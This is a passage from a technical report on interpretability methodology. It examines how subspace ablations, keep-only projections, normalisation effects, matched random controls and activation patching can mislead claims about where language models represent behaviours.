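A pair of ablations can give clean results even when the subspace isn't small. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) studied small networks that learn to add two numbers modulo 97, where the total starts again from 0 after 96. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones, and this delayed improvement is called grokking.

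One of the networks has a single layer of 128 hidden units. Mehendale and Chopra took the singular value decomposition of its first weight matrix and kept the fewest top directions that preserved 99 per cent of test accuracy. The network scored 99.26 per cent when they kept only the part of the hidden activations in this subspace, and 0.15 per cent when they kept only the rest. Chance is 1.03 per cent. Keeping a random subspace of the same rank gave 22.7 per cent, so the choice of directions mattered.

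But the subspace contained about 89 of the 128 directions, or 70 per cent, whereas the rank-2 subspace in Qwen3-8B covers 0.05 per cent of the available directions. This is too large to count as a localised solution by the definition in the first section. The result does show that about 39 directions are unnecessary for choosing the right answer.

Even the figure of 89 depends on the measure and on when in training it was taken. The count was about 110 when the network first solved new examples, fell to 65 at step 20,000, and rose to 89 by step 100,000. It fell mainly because the margins between the right answer's score and the best wrong one grew, and a network with larger margins can lose more directions before any answer changes. Mehendale and Chopra found no such fall when they counted the directions needed to keep the outputs within 10 per cent of their original values. That count was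 122 before the improvement, 122 at step 20,000 and 127 at the end. This continuous measure of the output revealed the threshold problem described in the second section.

The complement still affected the network. Random noise with 30 per cent of the activation's length lowered accuracy to 71 per cent when added inside the complement and to 92 per cent when added inside the subspace. The comparison somewhat favours the subspace, because the same total noise is spread over 89 directions in the subspace and only 39 in the complement. Still, it shows that directions can affect the network even if removing them doesn't change its answers.

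The same study contains a more convincing case of a small subspace. In a one-layer transformer trained on the same addition task, each of four weight matrices needed only 8 to 13 of its 97 to 128 directions. Truncating any one matrix to its top directions left accuracy above 99.7 per cent, while random subspaces of equal rank gave at most 12.5 per cent. Counting the directions needed to preserve the model's outputs, rather than its accuracy, gave nearly the same number, so large margins do not explain the low count.

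### Activations outside the normal range

Keeping only a few directions produces activations that the network would never produce itself. Suppose normal activations varied equally in 4,096 directions, with a standard deviation of 1. They would typically lie about 64 units (√4,096) from their average. A centred test that keeps two directions sets the other 4,094 to their average, which would leave the activations only about 1.4 units away. Each coordinate would still have a plausible value, but no ordinary input sets so many of them to exactly their average. Some of these edits also change the vector's length, which can amplify the kept part when the next layer normalises its input, as the next section explains.

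An unusual activation can break the model, but it can also produce the expected behaviour by a route the model does not normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, construct a small example. Their network receives four numbers and has three units, each of which outputs zero if its result is negative:

- Unit 1 computes 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5.
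- Unit 2 computes h₂ − 0.5.
- Unit 3 computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

The network assigns an input to class A if the three outputs sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. The normal activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Unit 3 is inactive on all four. Grant and colleagues add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0). The network then chooses class A, as intended, but only because unit 3 has switched on.

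A keep-only test on the first two entries of this network can have the same problem. The table shows what happens to the class A activation (1, 0, 1, 0).

| Last two entries | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Set to zero | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Set to their average | (1, 0, 1, 0.25) | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |

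The model classifies all four inputs correctly under both edits, so the first two entries pass the keep-only test either way. With zeros, however, 80 per cent of the score comes from a unit that no normal input activates. The third entry is always 1 in normal use, which keeps that unit inactive. Replacing the entry with its average leaves it at 1, while setting it to zero lets the unit activate.

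Grant and colleagues call a departure from the normal range harmless if it doesn't affect the computation the claim is about, and pernicious if it activates such hidden routes. They recommend reporting how far edited activations depart from normal ones and repeating the edit in varied contexts. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers a practical way to measure the departure. For three kinds of edit to Gemma 3, it compares the cosine between edited and original activations, and the ratio of their lengths, with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. The edits moved activations about as far at a control token as at the token of interest, but their effects on the model's stated confidence differed greatly between the two tokens. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the effect on confidence.

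But distance from normal activations can't show whether a particular success came by the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful edits depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46 for detecting those edits. This is below chance, so edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to normal activations than genuine ones did.

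Optimised edits were especially likely to use the planted pathways. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction whose value can be swapped between two inputs to change the answer. When the planted pathways were visible in the activity of individual neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes on the pronoun task depended on them. When they barred the search from the main directions of variation and from the direction that worked in the unmodified model, it still succeeded on 8 to 26 per cent of examples, mostly through planted pathways.

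These edits swap values between inputs instead of deleting the complement, but the lesson probably carries over to keep-only tests. A search for a subspace that passes the keep-only test can select one that works through any route from heavily edited activations to the right output. In the logic study, removing the same subspace from otherwise intact activations destroyed the ability, so a hidden route is unlikely to be the whole explanation there. A keep-only result without a matching removal result does not provide this evidence against a hidden route.

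Liu and Chen also propose a check on the later layers, which limits each neuron there to the range it covers in normal runs that give the same answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard edits relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was the restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B. When that search excluded just one main component and the direction found earlier, 49 of 154 successes on a grammar task relied heavily on such neurons. The check caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-route successes when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6 per cent when only the combination of neurons was unusual, so a clean result does not rule out the second kind of route.

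A simpler control for a fine-tuned model is to apply the same keep-only edit, with the same U and μ, to the starting model. If the behaviour appears there too, the edit or the reference activation may be producing it, or the starting model may already have had a pathway for it that fine-tuning made easier to use.

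## Ruling out norm, scale and variance as the cause

Removing a subspace changes an activation's length and variance as well as its content, and a change in length or variance alone could alter the behaviour. Researchers usually check for this by separately removing a random direction. If the behaviour survives that removal, they credit the original effect to the fitted direction. This is a weak control because removing a random direction barely changes the activation's length or variance.

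### How little a random direction removes

An activation h of length 100 in 4,096 dimensions has a root-mean-square component of √(100²/4,096), or about 1.6, along a random unit direction. A behaviour direction with a cosine of 0.3 to h has a component of 30, so removing it deletes about 19 times as much length as removing the random direction. If deleting any 30 units disturbed the behaviour, the random control would not reveal it. Removing a random rank-4 subspace would still delete only about 3.1 units.

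*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) fitted a direction to predict annotated text scores in each of five sets of representations. The fitted directions held 1.63 to 4.82 per cent of the variance, while random directions held 0.049 to 0.259 per cent on average. Each fitted direction held more than any of the 500 random ones.

The gap arises when researchers remove a direction from the activations, but not when they steer by adding one. Adding any unit direction at the same strength changes the activation by the same length, so a plain random direction is already matched on norm. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used such a control for a direction that makes models decline to answer. Increasing the random direction's strength produced no clear trend in abstention, and the paper concludes that orientation matters,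 not just magnitude. That conclusion is reasonable for steering, although the control was run only once.

In a removal test, "equal norm" can simply mean that both directions have length one. Jalal-Kamali's random control direction in Llama had equal norm in this sense, so it probably removed far less than the fitted direction did.

### What normalisation does to the edited vector

Most current transformers normalise the residual stream before each attention and MLP part reads it. Layer normalisation computes

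L(h) = γ ⊙ (h − m(h))/σ(h) + β,

where m(h) is the average of the entries of h, σ(h) is their standard deviation, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and γ and β are learned. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) points out that the division by σ(h) differs from token to token, so no fixed linear map can reproduce it. Many recent models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes this as one scaling factor applied to everything that earlier layers added to the stream. Deleting one contribution changes the factor, and with it the weight of all the others.

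If we ignore the average and the learned terms, normalisation gives every vector the same length. We assume this length is 100, the same as the intact activation's, so normalisation leaves that activation unchanged. The table shows the effect of applying normalisation directly to the edited vector.

| Edit | Length after the edit | Normalisation multiplies the rest by |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the behaviour direction | 95.4 | 1.05 |
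| Remove a random direction | 99.99 | 1.0001 |
| Keep only the behaviour direction | 30 | 3.3 |
| Keep only a random direction | 1.6 | 64 |

After a removal, the amplification hides part of the damage. Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong one by 10, with 2 coming from the subspace and 8 from the complement. If the subspace is removed just before the final normalisation, the normalisation scales the remaining 8 up by 1.05 to 8.4, so the lead falls by 1.6 rather than 2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect by removing an attention head, holding every later component at its original output and letting only the normalisation factor change. This recovered a significant part of the lost lead. But in the true-or-false task that Ahmad and colleagues studied, renormalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the apparent compensation.

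Normalisation is a much bigger problem for the keep-only test. When the test keeps one direction, normalisation turns the kept part into a vector of length 100 along u or −u, whatever its original size, so a component of 0.1 ends up as large as one of 30.

Normalisation can make a distributed behaviour look localised by amplifying whatever remains after an ablation. Suppose h has length 100, which normalisation restores after each ablation. It has a component of 30 along u and 40 along an orthogonal direction v, and the behaviour appears when the two components add up to at least 50 after normalisation. The intact model has 70. Removing u leaves about 42, so the behaviour disappears. Keeping only u gives 100, so it survives. Together, the two tests suggest that u carries the behaviour, although v contributes more. Without the amplification, keeping only u would give 30, and the tests would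 correctly suggest that the behaviour needs both directions.

A centred keep-only test shortens the activation less because it leaves the average activation in the complement. If that average has length 80 and the kept component has length 30, the edited vector has length √(30² + 80²) ≈ 85, and normalisation multiplies it by only 1.17.

### Restoring the length or freezing the factor

The obvious correction is to multiply the edited vector by 100/30 to restore its original length. This doesn't affect the next normalisation, because positive scaling doesn't change its result, but it does affect the layers after that. Their outputs don't shrink with the stream, so an output of length 10 is a third as long as a stream of length 30 but only a tenth as long as one of length 100. Rescaling restores this balance, but it also makes the amplification of u permanent. It therefore suits removals, where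 the factor is close to 1, better than keep-only tests.

Another way to restore the length is to add a constant vector of length 95.4 in the complement, for example along the average activation. This keeps the component along u at 30, but the added vector may itself carry the behaviour, as a badly chosen average can.

A researcher can instead freeze the normalisation factor by recording σ for every token at every normalisation after the edit in an intact run, then using those values in the edited run. In the example above, keeping only u then gives 30, and the false pattern disappears. Gong and colleagues also found that freezing the normalisation sharpened their ranking of backup heads.

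Freezing introduces its own distortions. Later layers receive vectors of length 30 instead of the usual 100, so neurons with fixed thresholds may stay off. Attention scores multiply two such vectors, so if both are shortened, the scores fall to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of what they would be without freezing. The recorded factors also depend on the deleted part of the activation, and they exist only for the tokens of the intact run. Once the edited model writes a different word, there is no matching factor, so freezing works for scoring fixed answers but not for free generation.

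The frozen run estimates what the subspace contributed in the intact model, while the unfrozen run shows how the edited model behaves, so both are worth reporting when they differ.

An ablation in a model without normalisation layers has no amplification to correct. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every normalisation layer from the GPT-2 models, which raised the largest model's prediction loss by 0.03. But the removal required some fine-tuning, so ablation results from these models describe slightly different models from the originals, and the same procedure might change a newly fine-tuned behaviour.

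### Controls matched on norm and variance

A better control removes as much from each token's activation as the fitted subspace does, for example by replacing h with h − ‖Ph‖r, where r is a random unit direction. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used this control for an axis between visual and textual activations in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. Removing the axis in the first eight layers had an effect of 15.2 percentage points. Removing the same length along twenty random directions had an average effect of −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and no random direction had an effect close to that of the real axis.

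However, this control adds a large component along r instead of deleting a small one. The original component is only about 1.6, so subtracting 30 leaves about −28, which the model would almost never produce. The activation's length also rises to 104, whereas removing the behaviour direction lowers it to 95.4. The control may therefore do more damage than a fair comparison would.

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises this concern about its own random controls, which sometimes disrupted the model's predictions more than the selected directions did. It adds a control that replaces the selected direction with each of 20 directions from a sparse autoencoder, keeping the tokens and length the same. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a dictionary of directions in which activations commonly vary. These directions are more typical of the model than random ones, but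 some may represent something related to the behaviour.

Another option is to match the variance. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 closest in variance to the probe direction. Jiang aimed for matches within 20 per cent but widened that range when fewer than 200 directions qualified. In four small networks, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by 19 to 69 per cent, while removing the matched directions reduced it by less than 0.01 per cent. Some of the matches may have been loose, though, because most probe directions had tens of times the variance of a random one.

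In 128 dimensions, about 7 in 10,000 random directions have a cosine of at least 0.3, in absolute value, with a given direction. In a large model with 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero, so no practical search among random directions would find one.

The researcher can instead construct a direction with matching variance. Let p be a random combination of the top principal components and q a random combination of the rest, both of length one, with variances V_p and V_q. The direction cos φ · p + sin φ · q then has variance cos²φ · V_p + sin²φ · V_q. To match a target variance V, the researcher sets cos²φ = (V − V_q)/(V_p − V_q). If the edit removes the average along with the variation, the calculation should use mean squares instead of variances, and uncentred components.

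Comparing variances is also useful before any ablation. Jiang treats a single-direction result as uninterpretable if the probe's direction carries less than three times the variance of a random direction. In a pretrained Mamba model on the odd-or-even task, the ratio averaged 1.0, and removing the direction reduced performance by 0.02 per cent. Because the removal barely changed the activations, this small drop doesn't show that the model ignores the information.

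A random subspace of equal rank does not match this amount. Nadaf lists the missing usage-matched control as a limitation of the persona study, which is a worked case later in this report. For weight changes, the corresponding quantities are parameter count and update energy, which the medical case uses.

### Controls built like the fitted direction

Matching the amount removed doesn't rule out that the fitting procedure tends to find directions whose removal damages the model. One test is to scramble the labels. Let dᵢ be the difference between the activations for the two members of pair i, and let the fitted direction be the average of these differences over n pairs. The control is (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. It uses the same data and formula but breaks the link to the behaviour.

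The scrambling often works less well than it appears to. If every pair had the same difference d, any choice of signs would give a multiple of d, and the "random" control would be the fitted direction or its negative. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, show how to predict the problem. If u is the fitted direction, the standard deviation of the cosine between u and the scrambled directions is roughly

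A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce A. In 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the standard deviation of the cosine was between 0.44 and 0.92.

The comparison subspace can also come from a different model or input. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which studies bilingual models, removes a subspace fitted in a separately trained model, as well as five random subspaces of the same rank. For fine-tuning, a good equivalent is a subspace fitted in the same way to a harmless fine-tune of the same starting model. The two fine-tuned models would share a coordinate system, unlike separately trained models.

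Matched controls can be much more demanding than random ones. *PreSO* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how a hint shifts a model's activations on maths problems. With correct hints, rank-128 subspaces fitted to different problems of the same type overlapped by 0.58, against about 0.03 for random subspaces. Wrong hints, matched in length and in the size of the shift, gave an overlap of 0.30. The overlap for correct hints was therefore about 19 times the random reference but only about twice the matched one.

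### Matching the disturbance to unrelated outputs

Equal lengths don't guarantee equal disruption, because the later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore match controls on how much they change the model's answers to unrelated prompts. For a direction v added at strength c, they measure

κ = average KL(p(·|x) ‖ p_cv(·|x))

over neutral prompts x, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p is the intact model's prediction and p_cv is the steered model's. For small changes, κ is approximately ½c²vᵀFv, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. If vᵀFv is 0.04 for the fitted direction and 0.01 for a random one, the random direction needs twice the strength to reach the same κ.

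They applied this at layer 28 to a direction that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, using 128 test items and 320 draws from each of three control families. Every direction had a κ between 0.09 and 0.11. The fitted direction moved the score by 4.23.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effect | Draws at or above 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 to the fitted direction |
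|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random within the top 8 principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

The fitted direction beat the first two families at the 0.01 level but not the third. That failure is hard to interpret because all four scrambled directions that beat the fitted one were close to it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. Luo and colleagues still count the test as failed because they fixed the rule in advance, but they recommend publishing the cosines alongside the p-value. A researcher could also remove the fitted direction from each scrambled one before using it, to test whether the procedure finds other effective directions.

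Outperforming random directions also doesn't single out the fitted direction, because many other directions would do the same. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the fitted one had 73 per cent of the full effect, while random directions averaged 26.5 per cent. About a quarter of the effect could therefore come from disturbing the model in any way. These figures pool three families for one behaviour in one layer. Removal should distinguish between directions better, since removing a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the true one deletes only 9 per cent of the true direction's squared length.

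None of these controls checks whether the score measures the intended behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested this on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They used two models and two scoring methods, and the direction improved the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it worsened the score when the user was right, which suggests that it made the model oppose users in general.

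*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared similar controls across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. Raj chose the layer and strength on separate data and then fixed them, which gave 109 distinct settings. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. For each setting, Raj drew 20 directions from each family. The last column pools Raj's figures for the four models.

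| Control family | Average gain | Settings where the fitted direction beat the family's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal norm | 0.001 | 96% |
| Scrambled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, equal disturbance of unrelated outputs | 0.003 | 84% |

The families differ in the last column, although all have similarly little effect on average. Scrambled directions point towards the fitted one about as often as away from it, so their effects vary widely but cancel on average. This is probably why the fitted direction beat them less often than it beat the other families, and in only 53 per cent of settings in Llama 3.1.

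Raj's disturbance-matched controls had almost no effect on average, whereas those of Luo and colleagues had a quarter of the full effect. One likely reason is that Raj steered each behaviour both up and down, so a general disturbance that always pushes the answers one way would count as a gain in one direction and a loss in the other. Matching succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts in Mistral and over 99 per cent in the other three models.

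### The same check for a keep-only projection

A keep-only test also needs controls matched for length, because the main directions of a change, by construction, retain more of its length than random directions do. A random 128-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space keeps on average about 3 per cent of a vector's squared length, or about 18 per cent of its length.

Yang and colleagues faced this problem when they trained Qwen3 models to reproduce, without hints, the activations the same models had with hints. They kept only the part of the hint-induced shift in activations that lay in its 128 main directions. Using random directions or the directions of least variance instead gave lower accuracy. When they scaled both alternatives up to the length of the main part, the main directions still did better on two maths benchmarks with the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

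The length of the correction alone therefore probably doesn't explain the advantage. But the method adds the correction to the activation and then normalises the sum, which undoes part of the match, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Length could also affect their comparison of ranks, in which rank 128 did better than ranks 512 and 1,024, because a higher rank makes the correction longer.

### Strength sweeps

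Comparing the fitted direction with a matched control at many ablation strengths, rather than just one, can show whether ablating the control more strongly would have the same effect. If the control halves the behaviour only at three times the strength, but with similar side effects, the fitted direction is more efficient but not different in kind. If ablating the control damages ordinary text before it affects the behaviour at all, the size of the change is a poor explanation for the fitted direction's effect.

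The sweep needs a scale that is comparable across layers. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that layer, and calls the ratio η. Steering raised perplexity on ordinary text by 6.6 per cent on average, and the increase tended to be larger at higher η (rank correlation 0.82). In a removal, the corresponding ratio is ‖Ph‖/‖h‖, which is 0.3 in the example at the start of this section.

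Ahmad and colleagues use a scale based on the behaviour. If a direction's value is a on one input and a′ on a matched input of the opposite class, the dose of any replacement value v is

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), with m = (a + a′)/2.

The intact value has dose +1, the neutral midpoint 0 and the opposite class's value −1. In the earlier example, with values of 10 and 6, setting the neuron to zero has dose −4, far outside the natural range. Between −1 and +1, straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Beyond −1 the response flattened out. A zero ablation can therefore fall where the response is no longer proportional to the dose, so comparing it with a control at a natural dose would be misleading.

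Matching on κ doesn't replace a sweep. Luo and colleagues found that κ grew with the square of the strength, as the formula predicts, but the effect per unit of √κ changed with the strength, so a control that matches at κ = 0.1 may not match at 0.5.

### How many draws, and draws of what

If n of N control draws do at least as well as the fitted subspace, the p-value is (n + 1)/(N + 1), so it cannot be smaller than 1/(N + 1).

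| Draws per family | Smallest p-value | Smallest after correcting for three families |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 320 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Luo and colleagues first used 100 draws, but found that their test could not reach the 0.01 level after correction, however strong the effect, so they increased the number to 320. Raj used 20 draws per family and treats the comparison with the 97.5th percentile as descriptive. The Chameleon study also used 20, and reports a p-value below 0.0001 by assuming that the effects of random directions follow a normal distribution. Twenty draws can hardly confirm that assumption so far into the tail.

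A researcher who claims an effect only if the subspace beats every family doesn't need the correction. Failing any one test prevents the claim, so each test can use the full 0.01 level, and 99 draws per family are enough.

One random draw per case can be informative if there are many cases. *DV-Lens* (2026) edited weights to change how a model handles particular concepts, and compared each edit with one random edit of equal norm. The real edits succeeded in 30.8 per cent of cases and the random ones in 3.1 per cent. With 3,024 comparisons, the average gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but no single comparison has a meaningful p-value. *DV-Lens* states that its figure doesn't measure uncertainty across repeated draws.

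Drawing more random subspaces doesn't make up for having too few test inputs, and it doesn't show whether the result would hold in other training runs. Comparing the fitted subspace with five hundred random ones shows how unusual it is in one particular model, but fine-tuning with a different random seed could produce a model in which the same procedure finds nothing. Jiang compares ablations with random draws inside each model, but compares architectures across independently trained models. In the small Mamba on the odd-or-even task, the loss from erasure had a standard deviation of 40 points across four seeds, nearly as large as the average loss.

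Yang and colleagues repeated their full method and one baseline with four seeds, and the method's advantage held. They did not repeat the comparison with random and low-variance subspaces, so the evidence that the choice of directions matters is weaker than the evidence that the method works.

A researcher should also check that the test can detect a real effect. Luo and colleagues planted directions with a known cosine to the direction that changes the score fastest. With 100 draws per family, their procedure detected a cosine of 0.20 but not 0.15. The real direction's cosine was 0.154, so they could have concluded little from a failure at that setting. A direction that switches the output from English to French passed the full test in both models they tried, so the test, though strict, can be passed.

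### Controls for a rank-4 subspace

Suppose a researcher has fitted a rank-4 subspace with projector P in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Activations have length 100, and removing the subspace deletes a component of length 30. The top 16 uncentred principal components account for 55 per cent of the activations' squared length. R is the matrix of a random rank-4 subspace, made by orthonormalising four random vectors.

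| Control | How to build it | Typical length removed | If it does as much as the fitted subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rank | Replace h with h − RRᵀh | 3.1 | Losing any four dimensions may be enough |
| Equal norm | Subtract a vector of length ‖Ph‖ along RRᵀh | 30 | The size of the edit may explain the effect |
| Top components | Remove four random orthonormal combinations of the top 16 components | 37 | Any subspace the activations use heavily may do |
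| Equal variance | Mix those four with directions outside the top 16, with cos²φ = 0.65 | 30 | The amount of variance removed may explain the effect |
| Scrambled labels | Swap the labels in a random half of the pairs and refit | Measure it | The fitting procedure may be the cause, unless the overlap with P is high |
| Equal disturbance | Adjust the strength of a random removal until κ on unrelated prompts matches | Measure it | General disruption may explain the effect |
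| Harmless fine-tune | Fit four directions in the same way to a fine-tune on unrelated, harmless data | Measure it | The subspace may reflect fine-tuning in general |

The value 0.65 comes from the mixing formula. Four random directions in the top 16 components remove 4/16 × 5,500 = 1,375 units of squared length, and four outside those components remove about 4. The target is 30² = 900, so cos²φ = (900 − 4)/(1,375 − 4) = 0.65.

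The first six controls each need 99 draws to reach a p-value of 0.01, or 594 ablated runs over the test inputs. Scoring fixed answers makes this practical, because each run takes one forward pass per answer and no generation. The harmless fine-tune gives one subspace per training run, so three or four training runs are better than one. The researcher should then refit and retest the original subspace in several fine-tunes that differ only in their random seed.

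In the keep-only test, the random subspace would keep a vector of length 3.1. Direct normalisation would multiply that vector by 32, but the fitted subspace's vector by only 3.3. The comparison is fairer if the normalisation factor is frozen and the random vector is stretched to length 30 to match the fitted one.

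## Whether the effects of a subspace and its complement add up

If removing a subspace halves a behaviour, we can conclude that the subspace carries one half and its complement the other only if their effects add up to the effect of the whole activation. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) worked out when they do, and why part of an activation often changes the output more than the whole does. They studied activation patching, not ablation, but much of the arithmetic is the same.

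### Patching a whole activation or part of one

Activation patching needs two inputs that have different correct answers. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, the base input is a review whose writer found a film sweet and cherished it, and the source input is the same review with "vile" and "hated" in place of "sweet" and "cherished". Both end with "This movie is", which the model should complete with "great" for the base input and "terrible" for the source input. The researcher stores an activation h_s from the source run, then runs the base input and replaces the base activation h_b with h_s at the same layer and token. The effect is the change in z, which is the raw score of "terrible" minus that of "great".

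Let Δ = h_s − h_b. Patching the whole activation adds all of Δ to h_b. Patching only a subspace adds PΔ, and patching its complement adds (I − P)Δ.

An ablation is a patch from an artificial source. Removing a subspace adds −Ph to the activation h, which is the same as patching that subspace from the zero vector, and centred removal patches it from the mean. To study fine-tuning, we can use the starting model's activation as the base and the fine-tuned model's activation on the same input as the source, so that Δ is the change due to fine-tuning.

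### Why the effects add up to first order

Let w be the gradient of z, which gives the change in z per unit of change in each entry of the activation. A small change v then alters z by about w·v. Since PΔ and (I − P)Δ add up to Δ,

w·Δ = w·PΔ + w·(I − P)Δ.

The left side is the effect of the whole, and the right side is the sum of the effects of the part and its complement. The equation holds to first order, so it leaves out terms that grow with the square or a higher power of the change. The part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the complement pushes the output in the opposite direction.

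The same reasoning gives the range of possible effects. Patching along a unit direction d adds (d·Δ)d, so its effect is (w·d)(d·Δ) = dᵀ(wΔᵀ)d. An expression of this form depends only on the symmetric part of the matrix, sym A = ½(A + Aᵀ). Averaged over pairs of inputs, the effect is therefore dᵀMd, where

M = sym E[wΔᵀ]

and E is the average. The trace of M, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the average of w·Δ, the effect of the whole. As d runs over all unit directions, dᵀMd takes every value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M. For a subspace of rank k, the effect lies between the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues and the sum of the k largest.

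For a single pair, the largest eigenvalue is ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖). This is greater than w·Δ unless w and Δ point the same way, so there is almost always a direction that outperforms the whole activation.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the input changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), and the output depends equally on both, so w = (1, 1). Then M has rows (1, ½) and (½, 0), its trace is 1, and its eigenvalues are (1 ± √2)/2, or 1.207 and −0.207. The table also shows the case w = (0, 1), in which the output depends only on the coordinate that the input does not change.

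| Gradient w | Effect of the whole | Best direction | What it adds | Its effect | What the complement adds | Its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.207 | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.207 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

In both rows, the best direction lies halfway between Δ and w. Its effect is larger than that of the whole space because it also moves the second coordinate, which no input in the example changes. The complement moves that coordinate back by the same amount. With w = (1, 1), the direction (1, 0), along which the activations differ, has an effect of exactly 1. The best direction's larger effect, 1.207, therefore doesn't mean that it isolates the information better.

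### Directions that join an ignored part to an unused one

The second row has the form of an illusion that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their illusory direction is the sum of two others. Activations vary along the first, which they call disconnected, but it does not affect the output. The second, which they call dormant, can affect the output, but activations hardly vary along it. Patching along the sum uses the variation along the first direction to set a new value along the second, and so changes the output. The effect is largest when the two directions have equal weight.

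Their toy network turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, the same as if we had patched everything. Patching only the complement gives (3, −2, 5) and an output of 1, the same as if we had patched nothing. So the direction seems to carry the whole effect and its complement none of it, although h₁ never affects the output and h₂ is zero on every input. The two effects add up to the full effect, so checking their sum would not reveal the problem.

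Removing a direction can produce the same illusion. Makelov and colleagues treat removal as a patch from zero and note that the same intuitions apply. For example, removing (1, 1)/√2 from the activation (4, 0) leaves (2, −2), so a coordinate that was always zero becomes −2. If the output depends on that coordinate, the behaviour changes, and a researcher might conclude that the removed direction carried the behaviour.

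Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They used gradient descent to find a direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so its output matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity to zero.

To test for the illusion, they split the direction v into the part that the output matrix maps to zero and the remainder, then patched along the remainder alone. If most of the effect disappears, it depended on the part mapped to zero. They also compared how widely activations spread along each part, since activations along a dormant part should barely differ between the two kinds of sentence. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100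 per cent means the wrong name overtakes the right one on average.

| Patch | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Ignored part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

No direction in the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so "ignored" there means ignored by the three attention heads that mainly copy the name. The residual-stream direction passes the test, but the MLP direction fails. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, although even there the direction they accept has a larger effect than the whole activation.

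### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects good directions. In the toy network, (0, 0, 1) is the obvious genuine direction. Removing its ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so it produces only 20 per cent of the effect.

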